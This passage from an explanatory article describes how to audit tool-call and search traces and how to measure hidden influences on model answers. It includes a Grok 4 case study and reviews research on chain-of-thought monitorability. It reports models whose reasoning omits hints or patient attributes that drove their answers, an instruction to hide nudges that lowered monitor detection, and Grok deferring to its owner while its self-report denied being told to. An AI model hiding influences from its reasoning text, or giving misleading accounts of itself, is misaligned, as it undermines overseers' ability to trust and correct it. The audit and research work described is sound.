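# Auditing tool calls and retrieval traces to find hidden influences on model answers

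## What a trace records and what it means to influence an answer

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, answer questions by generating text one small piece, or token, at a time. On its own, a model can draw only on the current conversation and its parametric knowledge, which is whatever it can state from training without retrieving anything. Most chatbots can now also search the web, open documents or run other programs before answering, and the software around the model logs those steps. Auditing tool calls and retrieval traces means reading that log, and sometimes rerunning the steps, to work out which pages, files or instructions shaped an answer, including ones the answer doesn't mention.

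Search logs are attractive because the alternatives, a model's written reasoning before it answers and its explanation afterwards, are weak evidence. The model being audited writes both, and experiments have found influences on answers that do not appear in the written reasoning. The model does not write the search log, but how much better the log is as evidence depends on what it records.

A trace is the ordered record of the prompts, tool calls, tool results, any reasoning text and the answer from one run. A tool call is a structured request from the model to an outside program, such as a search query or a shell command, and the tool result is what that program returns. The harness is the software around the model that runs the tool calls, assembles the model's input and usually writes the log. Reasoning text, also called chain of thought, is the intermediate text a model writes before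 its answer. A self-report is the model's own later account of what it did.

### One search, step by step

Anthropic's *Web search tool*, a documentation page for developers building on its Claude models, shows a short but complete trace. The trace is for a question about the birth date of Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory.

A run like this starts with a prompt from the user and a system prompt from the developer or the chatbot company. The system prompt is a block of standing instructions, which can include when to search. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave several OpenAI models the same 1,000 prompts and swapped the search instructions between models. Under its own instructions, o4-mini searched on 634 prompts, compared with 478 under those of GPT-5.3-chat. GPT-5.3-chat's count changed much less, from 140 to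 169, when it received o4-mini's instructions. So the model accounts for most of the difference, but a trace without the system prompt still leaves out one cause of the search. The researchers had to use system prompts that outsiders had reverse-engineered and posted online.

The decision to search comes next. In the Shannon trace, the model announces in one line that it will look the date up. Any reasoning text would also appear here, but an outside auditor who quotes Claude's reasoning is quoting a second model's paraphrase. According to Anthropic's documentation page *Thinking*, developers never receive Claude's raw reasoning. A different model summarizes it, and on recent models even the summary is hidden unless the developer asks for it. The response also includes an encrypted copy of the full reasoning so that the conversation can continue. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, does not return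 its models' raw reasoning either.

The model then issues the tool call, which contains the name of the search tool, an identifier and the query "claude shannon birth date". The query is better evidence than an explanation because the search ran on exactly these words. But the model wrote them, so they can include information it already had. The query "claude shannon april 30 1916" might have returned the same page, but it would have shown that the model had the date before it searched. Amani and colleagues traced where the words in queries came from and found that first queries drew mostly on the conversation and later ones increasingly on earlier results, while a small but growing share of words had no visible origin. They add that they cannot cleanly tell whether a word came from retrieved evidence or parametric knowledge. Traces can also omit queries. OpenAI tells developers that its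 search records "usually (but not always)" include them.

Anthropic's *Server tools* explains that the company's servers, rather than the model, run the search and insert the result directly after the call. (When a developer connects their own tool, the developer's program does this, and the developer is the author of the result.) The Shannon result has one entry, which contains the address and title of a Wikipedia article, the date of its last update, and a long encrypted string that holds the page content. Anthropic's servers can decrypt the string on the next turn, but the developer cannot read it. The log therefore shows which page came back but not its wording. Anyone can open the article again, though it may have changed. A search that breaks produces an error entry, and one that matches nothing produces an empty list. Either result rules out that search as the source of a claim.

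Search results may be filtered or shortened before they reach the model. The basic version of the tool puts every result into the model's input. In newer versions, Claude first writes and runs code that filters the results, and only the output of that code reaches the input. A developer can choose a setting that drops the filtered-out material from the response, so the log no longer shows what the search returned. OpenAI has settings that limit how much page text its models receive. A list of addresses in a log can therefore overstate how much text the model received, sometimes by a lot.

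Research in the Shannon run ends there, but harder questions take more rounds. Anthropic says one to three searches are typical for a single fact and ten or more for a comparison. OpenAI's records list searching, opening a page and looking for a phrase within a page as separate actions. The last two help narrow down what may have influenced the answer, because opening a page is a more specific act than receiving its address among fourteen others.

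The trace ends with the model's answer, which gives April 30, 1916 as the date and Petoskey, Michigan as the place, and cites the Wikipedia article. The log attaches a quotation from the article, cut off at 150 characters, that includes Shannon's dates of birth and death and the start of a list of professions, but not Petoskey. The model may well have taken the birthplace from further down the page, or from training, and the readable part of the trace does not show which. Citations can also be incomplete. Amani and colleagues found claims in chatbot answers that were supported by search results the answers never cited. OpenAI gives developers a list of retrieved addresses, which is often longer than the list of citations, but describes it as everything "the model consulted when forming its response", which does not distinguish retrieving a page from using it.

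If the user now asks how the model knew, the model will generate a self-report, which need not match the records from the search engine or harness.

### Exposure and influence

Everything the harness logged about Shannon concerns exposure, meaning that a piece of information was in the model's input. Influence is a difference the information made to the answer, measured against runs without it. Anthropic lists established facts among the things Claude normally answers without searching, and the birth date of a famous mathematician is surely one, so the model would probably have given the same date without the Wikipedia page. In that case the page had no influence on the answer, even though the trace shows a search, a page, an answer and a citation that are all consistent.

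The same gap affects citations. A reader can open a source to check whether it supports a sentence, but this doesn't establish citation faithfulness, which means that the answer depended on the source. A model can write the sentence first and then attach a source that fits, which researchers call post-rationalisation. Influences can also be missing from the log, since what a model learned in training can drive an answer without leaving an entry.

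Measuring influence takes a second set of runs. In a counterfactual replay, an investigator reruns a saved trace with one element changed and everything else held fixed. To test the influence of a retrieved page, the investigator has to choose how to remove it. They can delete the page and leave a gap, replace it with an unrelated one, or let the search engine promote the next result, which may contain the same fact. Each choice can give a different answer. Epidemiologists face the same problem. *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* (Höfler, 2005) gives the case of a heavy smoker who died of lung cancer at 54. How long he would have lived without the cancer depends on whether one imagines that chemotherapy prevented it or that he never smoked, because never smoking would also have lowered his risk of heart disease.

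### Total effect and excess fraction

Let p1 be the rate at which a model gives a certain answer when an item is in its input, and p0 the rate when the item is absent. Two quantities follow:

- total effect = p1 − p0
- excess fraction = (p1 − p0) / p1

Suppose a model recommends a particular product in 20% of runs without a certain web page and in 80% of runs with it. The page's total effect is 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60, and the excess fraction is 0.60 / 0.80 = 0.75, so at least 75% of the recommendations made with the page present would not have been made without it.

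The "at least" comes from counting. If 80 of 100 runs with the page recommend the product, and about 20 of the same 100 would have recommended it without the page, then at most 20 of the 80 recommendations would have appeared anyway, and at least 60 needed the page. The true number can be higher, because the page may also have stopped some runs from recommending the product. If the 20 runs that would have recommended it without the page are exactly the 20 that didn't recommend it with the page, then all 80 recommendations needed the page. *Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2013) derives these limits in general form. In this example, they put the share of recommendations that needed the page between 75% and 100%. The share is exactly 75% if the page never stops a run from recommending the product, but the two rates are not enough to confirm that assumption.

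Their result requires that the presence of the item be unrelated to what the model would have answered anyway. Replay meets this condition because the investigator decides which runs get the page. Ordinary logs do not, because the page retrieved depends on the query, the query depends on the user's question, and people whose questions bring up a product page may already be asking about that product. Comparing logged runs that retrieved a page with runs that did not therefore mixes the effect of the page with the effect of the question.

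The rates also have to exceed the noise baseline, which is how much outputs differ between identical runs. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) used these two measures to study how details in a prompt affect a model's answers. It counted only total effects above 0.08. With 100 runs on each side, chance can produce an apparent effect that large up to 14% of the time. The study used 1,000 runs on each side, which reduces that figure to about 0.02%.

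A model can use an item without needing it, and the excess fraction misses some of this use. Bürger and colleagues imagine a model that diagnoses patients and relies on one laboratory value whenever it is available. The model is always right with the value and right half the time without it, when it falls back on other evidence. The excess fraction is 0.5, even though the value shaped every correct answer the model gave when it was available. A model that used the value in only half of its runs, and other evidence in the rest, could produce the same two rates. *Redundant causation from a sufficient cause perspective* draws the same distinction in epidemiology, separating cases of disease in which the exposure was a cause from the narrower group, called excess cases, that would not have occurred without it during the study. A low excess fraction therefore doesn't prove that a model ignored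 a page. For Shannon's birth date, it would be close to zero even if the model had copied the date from Wikipedia.

### Why the rates cannot settle a single run

An auditor often has one answer to explain, perhaps one that caused a complaint. If that answer is drawn at random from the 80 recommendations, the chance that it needed the page is at least 75%, but the auditor still doesn't know which of the 80 needed it.

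Statisticians met this problem in court cases about drugs and disease. Dawid, Musio and Fienberg (2013), in *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality*, illustrate it with a headache. In a trial, 30% of patients recover within half an hour with aspirin and 12% without. Ann took aspirin and recovered. Given these rates, the probability that the aspirin caused her recovery is somewhere between 60% and 100%. A larger trial of the same kind would not narrow that range, because nobody can observe the same Ann at the same moment without the pill. Any value in such a range fits the data equally well, as *Statistical inference for the probability of necessity for causal attribution* (2025) explains, although knowing more about the individual can narrow it. As a rough rule, if the item more than doubles the rate of an answer, it is more likely than not that a given answer needed it. A smaller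 increase does not settle whether it did.

If removing a page from a trace flips the model's answer, that does not prove the page influenced it, even when both runs use the same random seed, the number that determines the model's random choices. Bürger and colleagues explain that removing any text slightly shifts the odds of the next token. At some point a different token comes out and the two runs diverge from there, so the answer may flip even if the model treated the page as irrelevant. Setting the temperature to zero, which makes the model always pick the likeliest token, does not solve the problem. Two seeds can even produce identical reasoning with the page present and then diverge once it is removed, so that the flip test labels one run as influenced and its exact duplicate as not.

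One exception, which Höfler mentions, is a bullet in a body that ballistics can match to one gun. The closest equivalent with a trace would be an answer that repeats a long, unusual string found on one retrieved page and nowhere else. That would be strong evidence that the string came from the page, but not that the rest of the answer did.

### Questions to put to every record

The same questions apply to a search log, a citation, a reasoning summary or a chatbot's apology.

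1. Who wrote it? The harness writes the entries for calls that ran and results that came back. The model writes the wording of its queries, its reasoning, its citations and its self-reports, and sometimes a second model rewrites the reasoning before anyone else reads it.
2. What is missing? Some gaps come from a setting or a company's policy, such as the system prompt or the text of a page, and someone with access could fill them. No log has an entry for what the model learned in training.
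3. Does it show use, or only exposure? If only exposure, the next thing to ask is whether anyone has rerun the trace without the item, how many times, and what they put in its place.

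## Grok 4's searches for Elon Musk's posts

Elon Musk's company xAI released the chatbot model Grok 4 on July 9, 2025. It can search the web and X, Musk's social network, and it shows users a list of its searches along with some reasoning text. Within two days, people reading those lists had noticed that Grok sometimes looked up Musk's opinion on a controversial question before answering.

Simon Willison (2025), an independent AI researcher, published a complete trace of one such run in his blog post *Grok*. He signed up for a paid account and typed, "Who do you support in the Israel vs Palestine conflict. One word answer only." The behavior appeared on his first attempt. Grok first wrote in its reasoning text that it has no personal opinions and that a search might help with a controversial topic. It then searched the web for "Elon Musk stance on Israel Palestine conflict" and X for "from:elonmusk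 (Israel OR Palestine OR Gaza OR Hamas)", which matches only posts from Musk's account that contain at least one of the four words. The searches returned 10 web pages and 19 posts, and Grok answered "Israel".

Both queries were about Musk's views, and Grok ran no search on the conflict itself. The reasoning text also disclosed the search for Musk's views, describing Grok as "looking at his views to see if they guide the answer". An auditor with either the queries or the reasoning text would have found the search. Only the reasoning text includes a purpose for it, and that purpose is the model's own description.

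Willison was following up on a finding that Jeremy Howard, a data scientist, had posted a day earlier. According to MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025), 54 of the 64 citations that Grok gave Howard on an Israel-Palestine question referred to Musk's views. In a post that ForkLog reproduced, Howard wrote that he had used a fresh chat with no custom instructions, so he had not set Grok up to favor Musk.

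The Decoder's *Grok 4 is not officially instructed to follow Musk’s views* (2025) reported that other users saw Grok 4 search for Musk when asked about abortion and the First Amendment, but not when asked about the best type of mango. The news agency AFP ran its own tests, reported in eNCA's *Latest Grok chatbot turns to Musk for some answers*. When asked "Should we colonize Mars?", Grok looked up Musk's latest posts and gave his opinion as its main response. It did not cite him on most questions.

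### The same question with the opposite answer

X user @wasted_alpha put Willison's question to Grok 4 and got "Palestine". Willison's post includes a screenshot. In its reasoning text, Grok wrote that its guidelines suggest searching for diverse sources, but it first searched for posts about the conflict from its own account. Finding nothing recent, it searched the web for "Grok AI stance on Israel Palestine conflict" and got pages from outlets including Al Jazeera, NPR and CNN.

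The same user pointed out that the wording of the question mattered. When Willison changed "Who do you support" to "Who should one support", Grok ran three web searches and two on X. It wrote a long answer with a table of arguments on each side instead of the one word requested.

The first two runs can't establish that Musk's posts led Grok to answer "Israel" and other pages led it to answer "Palestine", because the runs differed in everything after the prompt, including the reasoning and the queries. Grok might also give either answer on different occasions without searching. The comparison of wordings is similarly weak because Willison described one run of the new wording, and @wasted_alpha's result had already shown that the old wording could lead to different searches.

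These reports don't establish how often Grok 4 searches for Musk's posts either. Willison knew of three runs with a search for Musk, including his own, and one without. People post screenshots of surprising behavior, so three out of four is probably not representative. Howard's 54 out of 64, or 84%, is the share of citations about Musk on one question, not the share of runs that searched for him. A single search of Musk's account can supply many citations.

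### Why Grok searched for Musk

The simplest explanation for the searches would have been an instruction in the system prompt. Willison asked Grok to repeat its system prompt and then the instructions for its search tool, and neither mentioned consulting Musk. Grok generated both responses, so they could be incomplete. Willison thought it unlikely that Grok had withheld anything, because the prompt told it not to mention its guidelines unless a user explicitly asked for them.

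For controversial questions that need a search, the Grok 4 prompt included an instruction to "search for a distribution of sources that represents all parties/stakeholders". The line also appears in the copy of the prompt reprinted in *Don't Change My View* (2025), a paper on auditing models for ideological bias. A response with 54 of 64 citations about one person did not follow this instruction.

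Willison's best guess was that Grok "knew" that xAI had built it and that Musk owned xAI, so it often looked for Musk's view when asked for its own. xAI gave much the same explanation on July 15. It said that when a user asks "What do you think?", the model reasons that an AI has no opinion but, knowing that it comes from xAI, looks for statements by xAI or Musk "to align itself with the company".

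Some of the reasoning text fits this account. Engadget's *Grok 4 reportedly checks Elon Musk's views before offering its opinion* quotes one line: "As Grok, built by xAI, alignment with Elon Musk's view is considered." The different result for "who should one" also fits, although a single run is weak evidence. The Mars question fits less well because it does not ask what Grok thinks, although a model could read it that way.

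ForkLog concluded from the searches that xAI had specifically tuned Grok to consider Musk's politics. The log cannot rule this out, because the query would look the same whether xAI had trained the habit deliberately or it had emerged unintentionally from other training.

Grok's own account was less useful than either record. When AFP asked Grok whether its programming included instructions to consult Musk's opinions, it answered that it did not and that looking him up was "not a default or mandated step". This was accurate about the visible prompt, but it would have given a user little reason to expect the searches that Willison and Howard found.

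### Changing the prompt

xAI first responded by editing the system prompt. By July 13, according to The Decoder, the prompt told Grok not to base its preferences on public statements by its developers, particularly Musk. It also said that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works", which suggests that xAI did not think the prompt alone was to blame.

Two more edits to the prompt followed, which Willison (2025) described in a post on July 15. One added an instruction that Grok's responses "must stem from your independent analysis" rather than from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. When users asked for Grok's surname, it had also been searching the internet and picking up a viral meme in which it had called itself "MechaHitler", so the other edit added instructions to distrust outside sources and avoid searching the web or X for questions about its own identity,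 behavior or preferences.

The Decoder's headline, *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views*, is stronger than xAI's statement that it had "mitigated" the issue and was still monitoring it.

The instruction to avoid searching makes the log less useful for checking the fix. If Grok follows the instruction, searches for Musk's posts disappear from the log, but anything the model learned about his views in training remains and could still lead to the same answers.

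Musk can figure in an answer even when a search finds nothing directly relevant, as in one of Howard's runs, which AFP also describes. Howard asked whom Grok supported for mayor of New York. Grok looked at polls, then at Musk's posts, and noted that the latest ones did not mention the election. It then wrote that the proposals of the Democratic candidate Zohran Mamdani, such as a $30 minimum wage, "could conflict with Elon's vision". Its idea of that vision may have come from training or from Musk's posts on other subjects. In this run, the reasoning text was more informative than the search results.

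### Audits of later versions

Later audits of Grok examined its politics and sources more broadly, and they don't settle whether newer versions still look up Musk before giving an opinion. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) compared conversations about abortion with Grok 3, collected in February 2026, and Grok 4.3, collected that July. Grok 3 took a position in at most 8% of its answers to the first test question and to the first message pressing it for one. Grok 4.3 gave a position to 34% of strongly liberal users on the first test question alone. The content of the answers also changed considerably. The audit notes that the trend matches Musk's public statements, but that the data don't show why Grok's behavior changed.

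In October 2026, the research team Convovo asked Grok 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol to choose a candidate in each of 479 races for Congress and state governor, with search on and three runs per race. According to the Taiwanese news report *AI也有政黨傾向？* (林, 2026), Grok chose the Republican in 952 of the 1,038 answers that named a major-party candidate, or 92%. GPT-6.1 Sol chose the Democrat in 97% of such answers.

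In a follow-up with search turned off, Grok refused all three times in 441 of the 479 races. This doesn't establish that search results were driving its choices, because the follow-up question also listed the candidates' names and parties, which the original had not, and either change could have caused the refusals. Convovo also ran the original question with search off, which is the better comparison, but 林 does not give the results. Convovo has published the search sources, so others can check how many concern Musk.

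Miyazaki and Thompson (2026), in *Inside AI's election news diet*, traced what five models searched for, found and cited on the 2026 Senate races. They reported that Grok relied heavily on the *New York Times*, but that is weak evidence of where Grok looks when a user asks for its own opinion on Israel or immigration.

### What a controlled test would have to vary

The most direct test would start from Willison's trace and regenerate the answer many times with Musk's 19 posts and many times without them, to see whether the difference exceeds the noise baseline. The 10 web pages would need the same test, since they also came from a search for Musk's stance. Removing all the results would still leave the search query, which contains Musk's name, and what the model learned about him in training. Separating these influences requires several comparisons that each change one thing.

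| Change to the run | What a difference in answers would indicate |
|---|---|
| Replace the posts with invented ones in which Musk takes the opposite position | The answer depends on what the posts say |
| Keep the text of the posts but attribute them to an unknown user | Musk's name matters, apart from his arguments |
| Turn search off and leave the question unchanged | Access to search affects the answer |
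| Name a different developer in the system prompt | Grok's association with xAI affects the answer, as the company's explanation implies |
| Change "who do you" to "who should one" | The wording affects the answer |
| Restore the system prompt from before the July edits | The edits changed the answers, and not only the searches |

The first two changes should start from the saved trace, so that the queries stay fixed. The others should let Grok search again where it can, because they may affect whether it searches as well as how it answers. An investigator would need to record these two outcomes separately.

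If Grok would say "Israel" most of the time anyway, a match with Musk's position is weak evidence that it deferred to him. A better test would use questions on which Musk's known position differs from the answer Grok usually gives without searching. It should also include some questions on which he has no known position and some, like the mango question, on which there is no reason to consult him.

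Outsiders would struggle to run all of this. xAI changed Grok's instructions repeatedly that week, including on July 11, the day Willison published his trace, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. Runs from different days may therefore have had different prompts. Researchers who use xAI's programming interface can choose their own system prompt, but Convovo added none and still found about 1,240 extra input tokens in each request to Grok, which it could neither read nor remove. The interface can also behave differently from the consumer app, where Willison saw the searches. In Convovo's tests, the app refused an election question that the programming interface often answered. Researchers also lose access to old models. Grok 3 was already unavailable when *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* appeared, so nobody outside xAI can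 repeat the paper's February conversations.

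## Experiments on whether reasoning text admits an influence

An influence like Musk's posts is easier to study when researchers plant it themselves. They add a hint or a fact to a prompt, measure how much it changes the answers, and check whether the reasoning text mentions it.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) describes the usual experiment. The model answers a multiple-choice question. The researchers then add a line such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C", where C is an option the model did not choose. If the model switches to C, they check whether its reasoning text mentions the professor. They can also give the hint less openly, for example in a block of metadata.

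*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) describes an early version of this experiment, in which models rarely mentioned the features that had biased their answers. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) tested newer models that write long reasoning texts, and reported that one of them, DeepSeek-R1, acknowledged hints only 39% of the time. Zaman and Srivastava tested three small models and found that, for every dataset and type of hint, at least 80% of the texts that led to the hinted answer did not mention the hint.

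These experiments rely on single switches, which can happen by chance. Many of their questions are also easy enough to answer without any reasoning text, so the text may be post-rationalisation. Emmons and colleagues made this objection in *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), arguing that a reader can rely on the text when the model needs it to reach the answer.

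### When a model needs its reasoning text

Bürger and colleagues tested that argument in October 2026. They think "necessary" is too coarse a term, because a model may need to reason in writing about one part of a problem but not another. They define four levels and illustrate them with a model that diagnoses patients and a reader who wants to know whether the patient's age affected the diagnosis.

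- Level 0: The model may not need the text at all. It could have reached the diagnosis before writing anything.
- Level 1: The model needs the text to reach the diagnosis, but not necessarily to take age into account. It might convert laboratory values into familiar units in writing, then factor in age at the last moment.
- Level 2: Age can only affect the diagnosis through the reasoning, perhaps by slightly biasing many steps that are mainly about something else.
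- Level 3.m: The model has to spend at least m consecutive steps mainly on age, where each step produces one token.

A case that meets one level also meets those below it.

Their monitorability score compares how often the text admits an influence with how often the influence must have occurred:

- monitorability score = articulation rate / excess fraction, capped at 1

The articulation rate is the share of runs whose reasoning text uses the item as a reason, among runs that had the item in the prompt and gave the answer in question. The excess fraction is the minimum share of those same runs in which the model would not have given that answer without the item.

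The web page that raised recommendations of a product had an excess fraction of 0.75, meaning that at least 75 of every 100 recommendations depended on it. If 30 of every 100 recommendations come with reasoning text that uses the page as a reason, the score is 0.30 / 0.75 = 0.40. The text therefore discloses the page in at most 40% of the recommendations that depended on it.

A high score is weaker evidence than a low one. The excess fraction is a minimum, so the true rate of disclosure can be lower than the score. A model could also score 1 by naming everything in the prompt as an influence. The score doesn't penalize this because the experiment cannot identify runs in which an item had no influence. Bürger and colleagues acknowledge that even a low score depends on the assumption that an item with a total effect above their threshold is important enough to belong in the text. The item might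 only have changed the answer in some close cases.

### Diagnoses influenced by the patient's sex

Bürger and colleagues tested four open models with up to 31 billion parameters, two from Alibaba's Qwen3 family and two from Google's Gemma 4 family. The main results are for Qwen3-8B. In the thyroid task, the model chose among 10 diagnoses using 22 attributes of a real patient, including age, sex, medical history and laboratory values. A second medical task used simulated patients and 48 possible conditions, and a third task asked which of 14 sports an Olympic athlete competed in. The researchers also included multiple-choice questions with hints to check their method against earlier work.

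To measure an attribute's effect, they compared the rates of correct answers with and without the sentence that contained it. They used 1,000 runs per condition to select attributes with a large enough effect, and another 1,000 per condition to calculate the scores. If they had used the same runs for both steps, attributes that passed the threshold by luck would have seemed more influential than they were, which would have made the scores too low.

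They also had the model answer without reasoning by starting its response with "The final answer is:". If the model then gave the correct answer a probability below 1%, they counted the reasoning text as necessary.

Another language model read the reasoning texts and labeled each attribute as absent, mentioned, or used to support or rule out an answer. Only the last label counted as articulation, because models often begin by repeating the patient's details without using them. The researchers labeled a sample by hand and agreed with the model's labels at least 93% of the time on each task.

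In the thyroid task, the patient's sex and "query on thyroxine" both affected diagnoses, but the reasoning texts almost never used either as a reason, so both scores were close to zero. "Query on thyroxine" records whether there was a question about the patient's use of thyroxine, a thyroid hormone. Averaged over cases in which the attribute's total effect was above the threshold, sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers that needed reasoning, and the thyroxine query at least 24%. These percentages don't apply to all diagnoses. Sex and age also had low scores in the other medical task.

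Post-rationalisation cannot explain these omissions, because the model could not have given the diagnosis before it reasoned. But sex might still have affected the final answer directly, without passing through the reasoning. To test this, the researchers took reasoning written without the attribute and found the earliest point at which the model had settled on an answer. They then added the attribute to the prompt, kept the reasoning and the model's internal record of it frozen, and made the model answer immediately. This produced only about 7% of the total effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine query. Most of the influence therefore passed through reasoning that did not mention it, which puts these cases at Level 2. The test covered one diagnosis, a mild form of underactive thyroid, with 13 cases for sex and 14 for the thyroxine query.

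Bürger and colleagues don't know why the texts omit these attributes. An attribute may slightly bias many steps, or the model may reason about it internally without writing it down. A more innocent possibility is that the model uses the right range for normal laboratory values, which differ between men and women, without saying so. An auditor checking for sex bias would still need to know that sex had affected the diagnosis.

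Removing a sentence removes its wording as well as the fact it states. The researchers required a large effect in more than five cases of the same diagnosis, which guards against an odd reaction to one prompt. But the prompts use the same template, so a consistent reaction to the wording of the thyroxine sentence could still meet that requirement.

They expect reasoning text to become reliable at Level 3.m if m is large enough, but they did not test this. They also did not test larger models or harmful behavior.

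The wording of a prompt can also affect how much the reasoning text reveals. Duzan (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*, compared nudges phrased as casual asides with direct instructions to follow the nudge and hide having done so. The casual nudges still changed behavior, but readers of the reasoning text detected them 41 to 46 percentage points less often in two of the four settings. Adding a system-prompt line that a developer might use to reduce bias lowered detection further, to as little as 5%, but the influence remained.

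xAI's instruction that Grok's responses come from "independent analysis" was a line of roughly this kind. It could have removed Musk from the reasoning text without removing his influence on the answers, although nobody has published a test of this.

### What readers learn from the reasoning text

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that reasoning text can omit a lot and still be worth reading. They accept that some misbehavior will go unnoticed, as with every other known method of oversight, but recommend using reasoning text alongside other methods because it can reveal an intent to misbehave.

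Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026), in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, measured how much the reasoning text helps in detecting a cue's influence on an answer. Looped models apply the same layers several times before producing each token, so they can do more computation without writing more. The researchers added cues to questions and had another language model judge whether the cue had driven the answer, based on the final response, the reasoning text, or both.

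In five of the eight tasks, the cue was the correct answer, presented as the user's guess. In the other three, it was a condition the model should take into account. The scores below are percentages, calculated with the same kind of formula as Bürger and colleagues' score. They are for the 2.6-billion-parameter version of Ouro, a looped model from ByteDance, at its default settings and with no instruction to hide the cue.

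| What the reader saw | Cue was the correct answer (5 tasks) | Cue was a condition (3 tasks) | All 8 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final response only | 5.7% | 86.2% | 35.9% |
| Reasoning text only | 55.8% | 99.4% | 72.2% |
| Both | 59.6% | 99.8% | 74.7% |

The results differ greatly between the two kinds of task, which the overall average doesn't show. In one kind, the final response usually reveals the condition, so the reasoning text adds fairly little. In the other, a correct answer looks much the same whether the model worked it out or copied the user's guess, so the reasoning text is almost the only clue. In the logic task, the guess raised Ouro's accuracy from 22% to 76%. The reader who saw only the final response scored 1%, while the reader who saw only the reasoning scored 73%.

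Wang and colleagues ran each question only four times with the cue and four times without it, so individual estimates of the cue's effect are noisy. This noise matters less for comparing readers, because they all judged the same runs. A bigger limitation for outside auditors is that a summary of Claude's or ChatGPT's reasoning may omit a cue that the original included, whereas Ouro's full reasoning text is available.

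The advantage may also shrink. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, reports that visible reasoning is becoming less informative and that nothing can fully replace it yet. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) suggests some reasons. Models that predict text better after their initial training can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so fewer tasks would reach even Level 1. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can also give models more control over what their reasoning text contains.

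### Disputes over how to measure faithfulness

Researchers disagree about what counts as admitting an influence. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, applied three methods to the same 10,276 reasoning texts from 12 open models, all from cases where the model had switched to the hinted answer. A search for set phrases found that 74.4% of the texts acknowledged the hint. Adding a panel of language models to judge the texts that the search had missed raised this to 82.6%. A separate judge, Claude Sonnet 4, produced a rate of 69.7%, because its test was whether the hint was a reason for the answer, not merely whether the text mentioned it.

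The gap was widest for hints that appealed to someone's opinion, where the panel method gave 97.3% and Claude gave 53.9%. The two methods also ranked the models differently, with Qwen3.5-27B first under the panel method and seventh under Claude. For DeepSeek-R1, the panel method gave 94.8% and Claude gave 74.8%. Chen and colleagues had reported 39%, but Young also used different prompts and a different version of the model.

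Claude's stricter question is more useful for an audit, because a text can mention a professor's opinion without using it. Bürger and colleagues' rule is similarly strict. A looser rule would probably have given higher scores in the thyroid task, since models often repeat the patient's details.

Zaman and Srivastava argue that a reasoning text that omits a hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful, because no short text can list everything that affected an answer. They took texts that had not mentioned the hint and replaced each one with three dots. The answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% of cases in one setting, so the original text had contributed to the answer in those cases even though it omitted the hint.

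They also generated many texts for each question. With the professor hint, Google's Gemma 3 4B had almost a 90% chance of mentioning the hint at least once in 16 texts that gave the hinted answer. An auditor who has only one text may be much less likely to see a mention. If each text had a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, at least one in 16 would do so about 89% of the time. For hints in metadata, generating more texts barely helped.

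The dispute is partly about the word "faithful". Zaman and Srivastava find that a hint or attribute can affect an answer through reasoning that never mentions it, as do Bürger and colleagues. In such cases, an auditor can't learn of the influence from the text, whether the text is called unfaithful or incomplete.

Another common test removes steps from the reasoning text and counts the text as more faithful if the answer changes. Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, compared this test with human labels and found that it tended to rate unfaithful texts as more faithful than faithful ones. It scored 0.349 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They suggest that a model that has really solved a problem can work out the answer without the missing step, while one that has written a justification for a particular answer cannot. A language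 model that read and judged the texts scored 0.782 overall, but only 0.679 on incorrect answers, which accounted for 69% of the unfaithful texts.

Human labels are also an imperfect standard, because people cannot see the model's internal computation. In an example from Angdembay and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B incorrectly answered E to a math problem. When given a hint toward the correct answer, B, it wrote a coherent derivation of B that never mentioned the hint and that could not be distinguished from a genuine solution by its text alone.

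*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) proposes measuring whether a person can follow the text and whether it contains all the reasoning needed to reach the answer. The derivation might also do well on these measures, since a text can meet both standards without disclosing the hint that led the model to its answer.

Researchers can avoid relying on human labels by building tasks in which they know what the model must have computed. But the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cautions that results from such tasks may not generalize to other tasks and models, and that training a model to do better on one faithfulness measure may not improve its results on others.

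### What a log shows about an influence in the prompt

In all the hint and attribute experiments, the influence was in the prompt, so a complete log would include it word for word, even when the reasoning text left it out. But the log of a thyroid case would contain all 22 attributes in one paragraph, with nothing to distinguish the patient's sex from an attribute that had no effect. An auditor could tell that the patient's sex affected the answer only by rerunning the case without it.

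Testing everything in a prompt this way takes a lot of computing. A single thyroid case requires 46,000 runs, 2,000 for each of 23 versions of the prompt (the original and one with each attribute removed). Bürger and colleagues reduced the number of runs by dropping attributes that showed little effect after the first 200 runs without them, but their experiments still took about 5,000 hours of computing on high-end AI chips. An auditor with less computing power could use the reasoning text to choose which items to test first, but should also test some that it doesn't mention.

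## Audit studies of search engines and recommender systems

Search engines rank web pages, and recommender systems select which videos or posts a platform shows each user. Neither produces anything like a language model's reasoning text, so researchers who suspect a hidden influence change one thing about the user, keep everything else the same, and compare the results.

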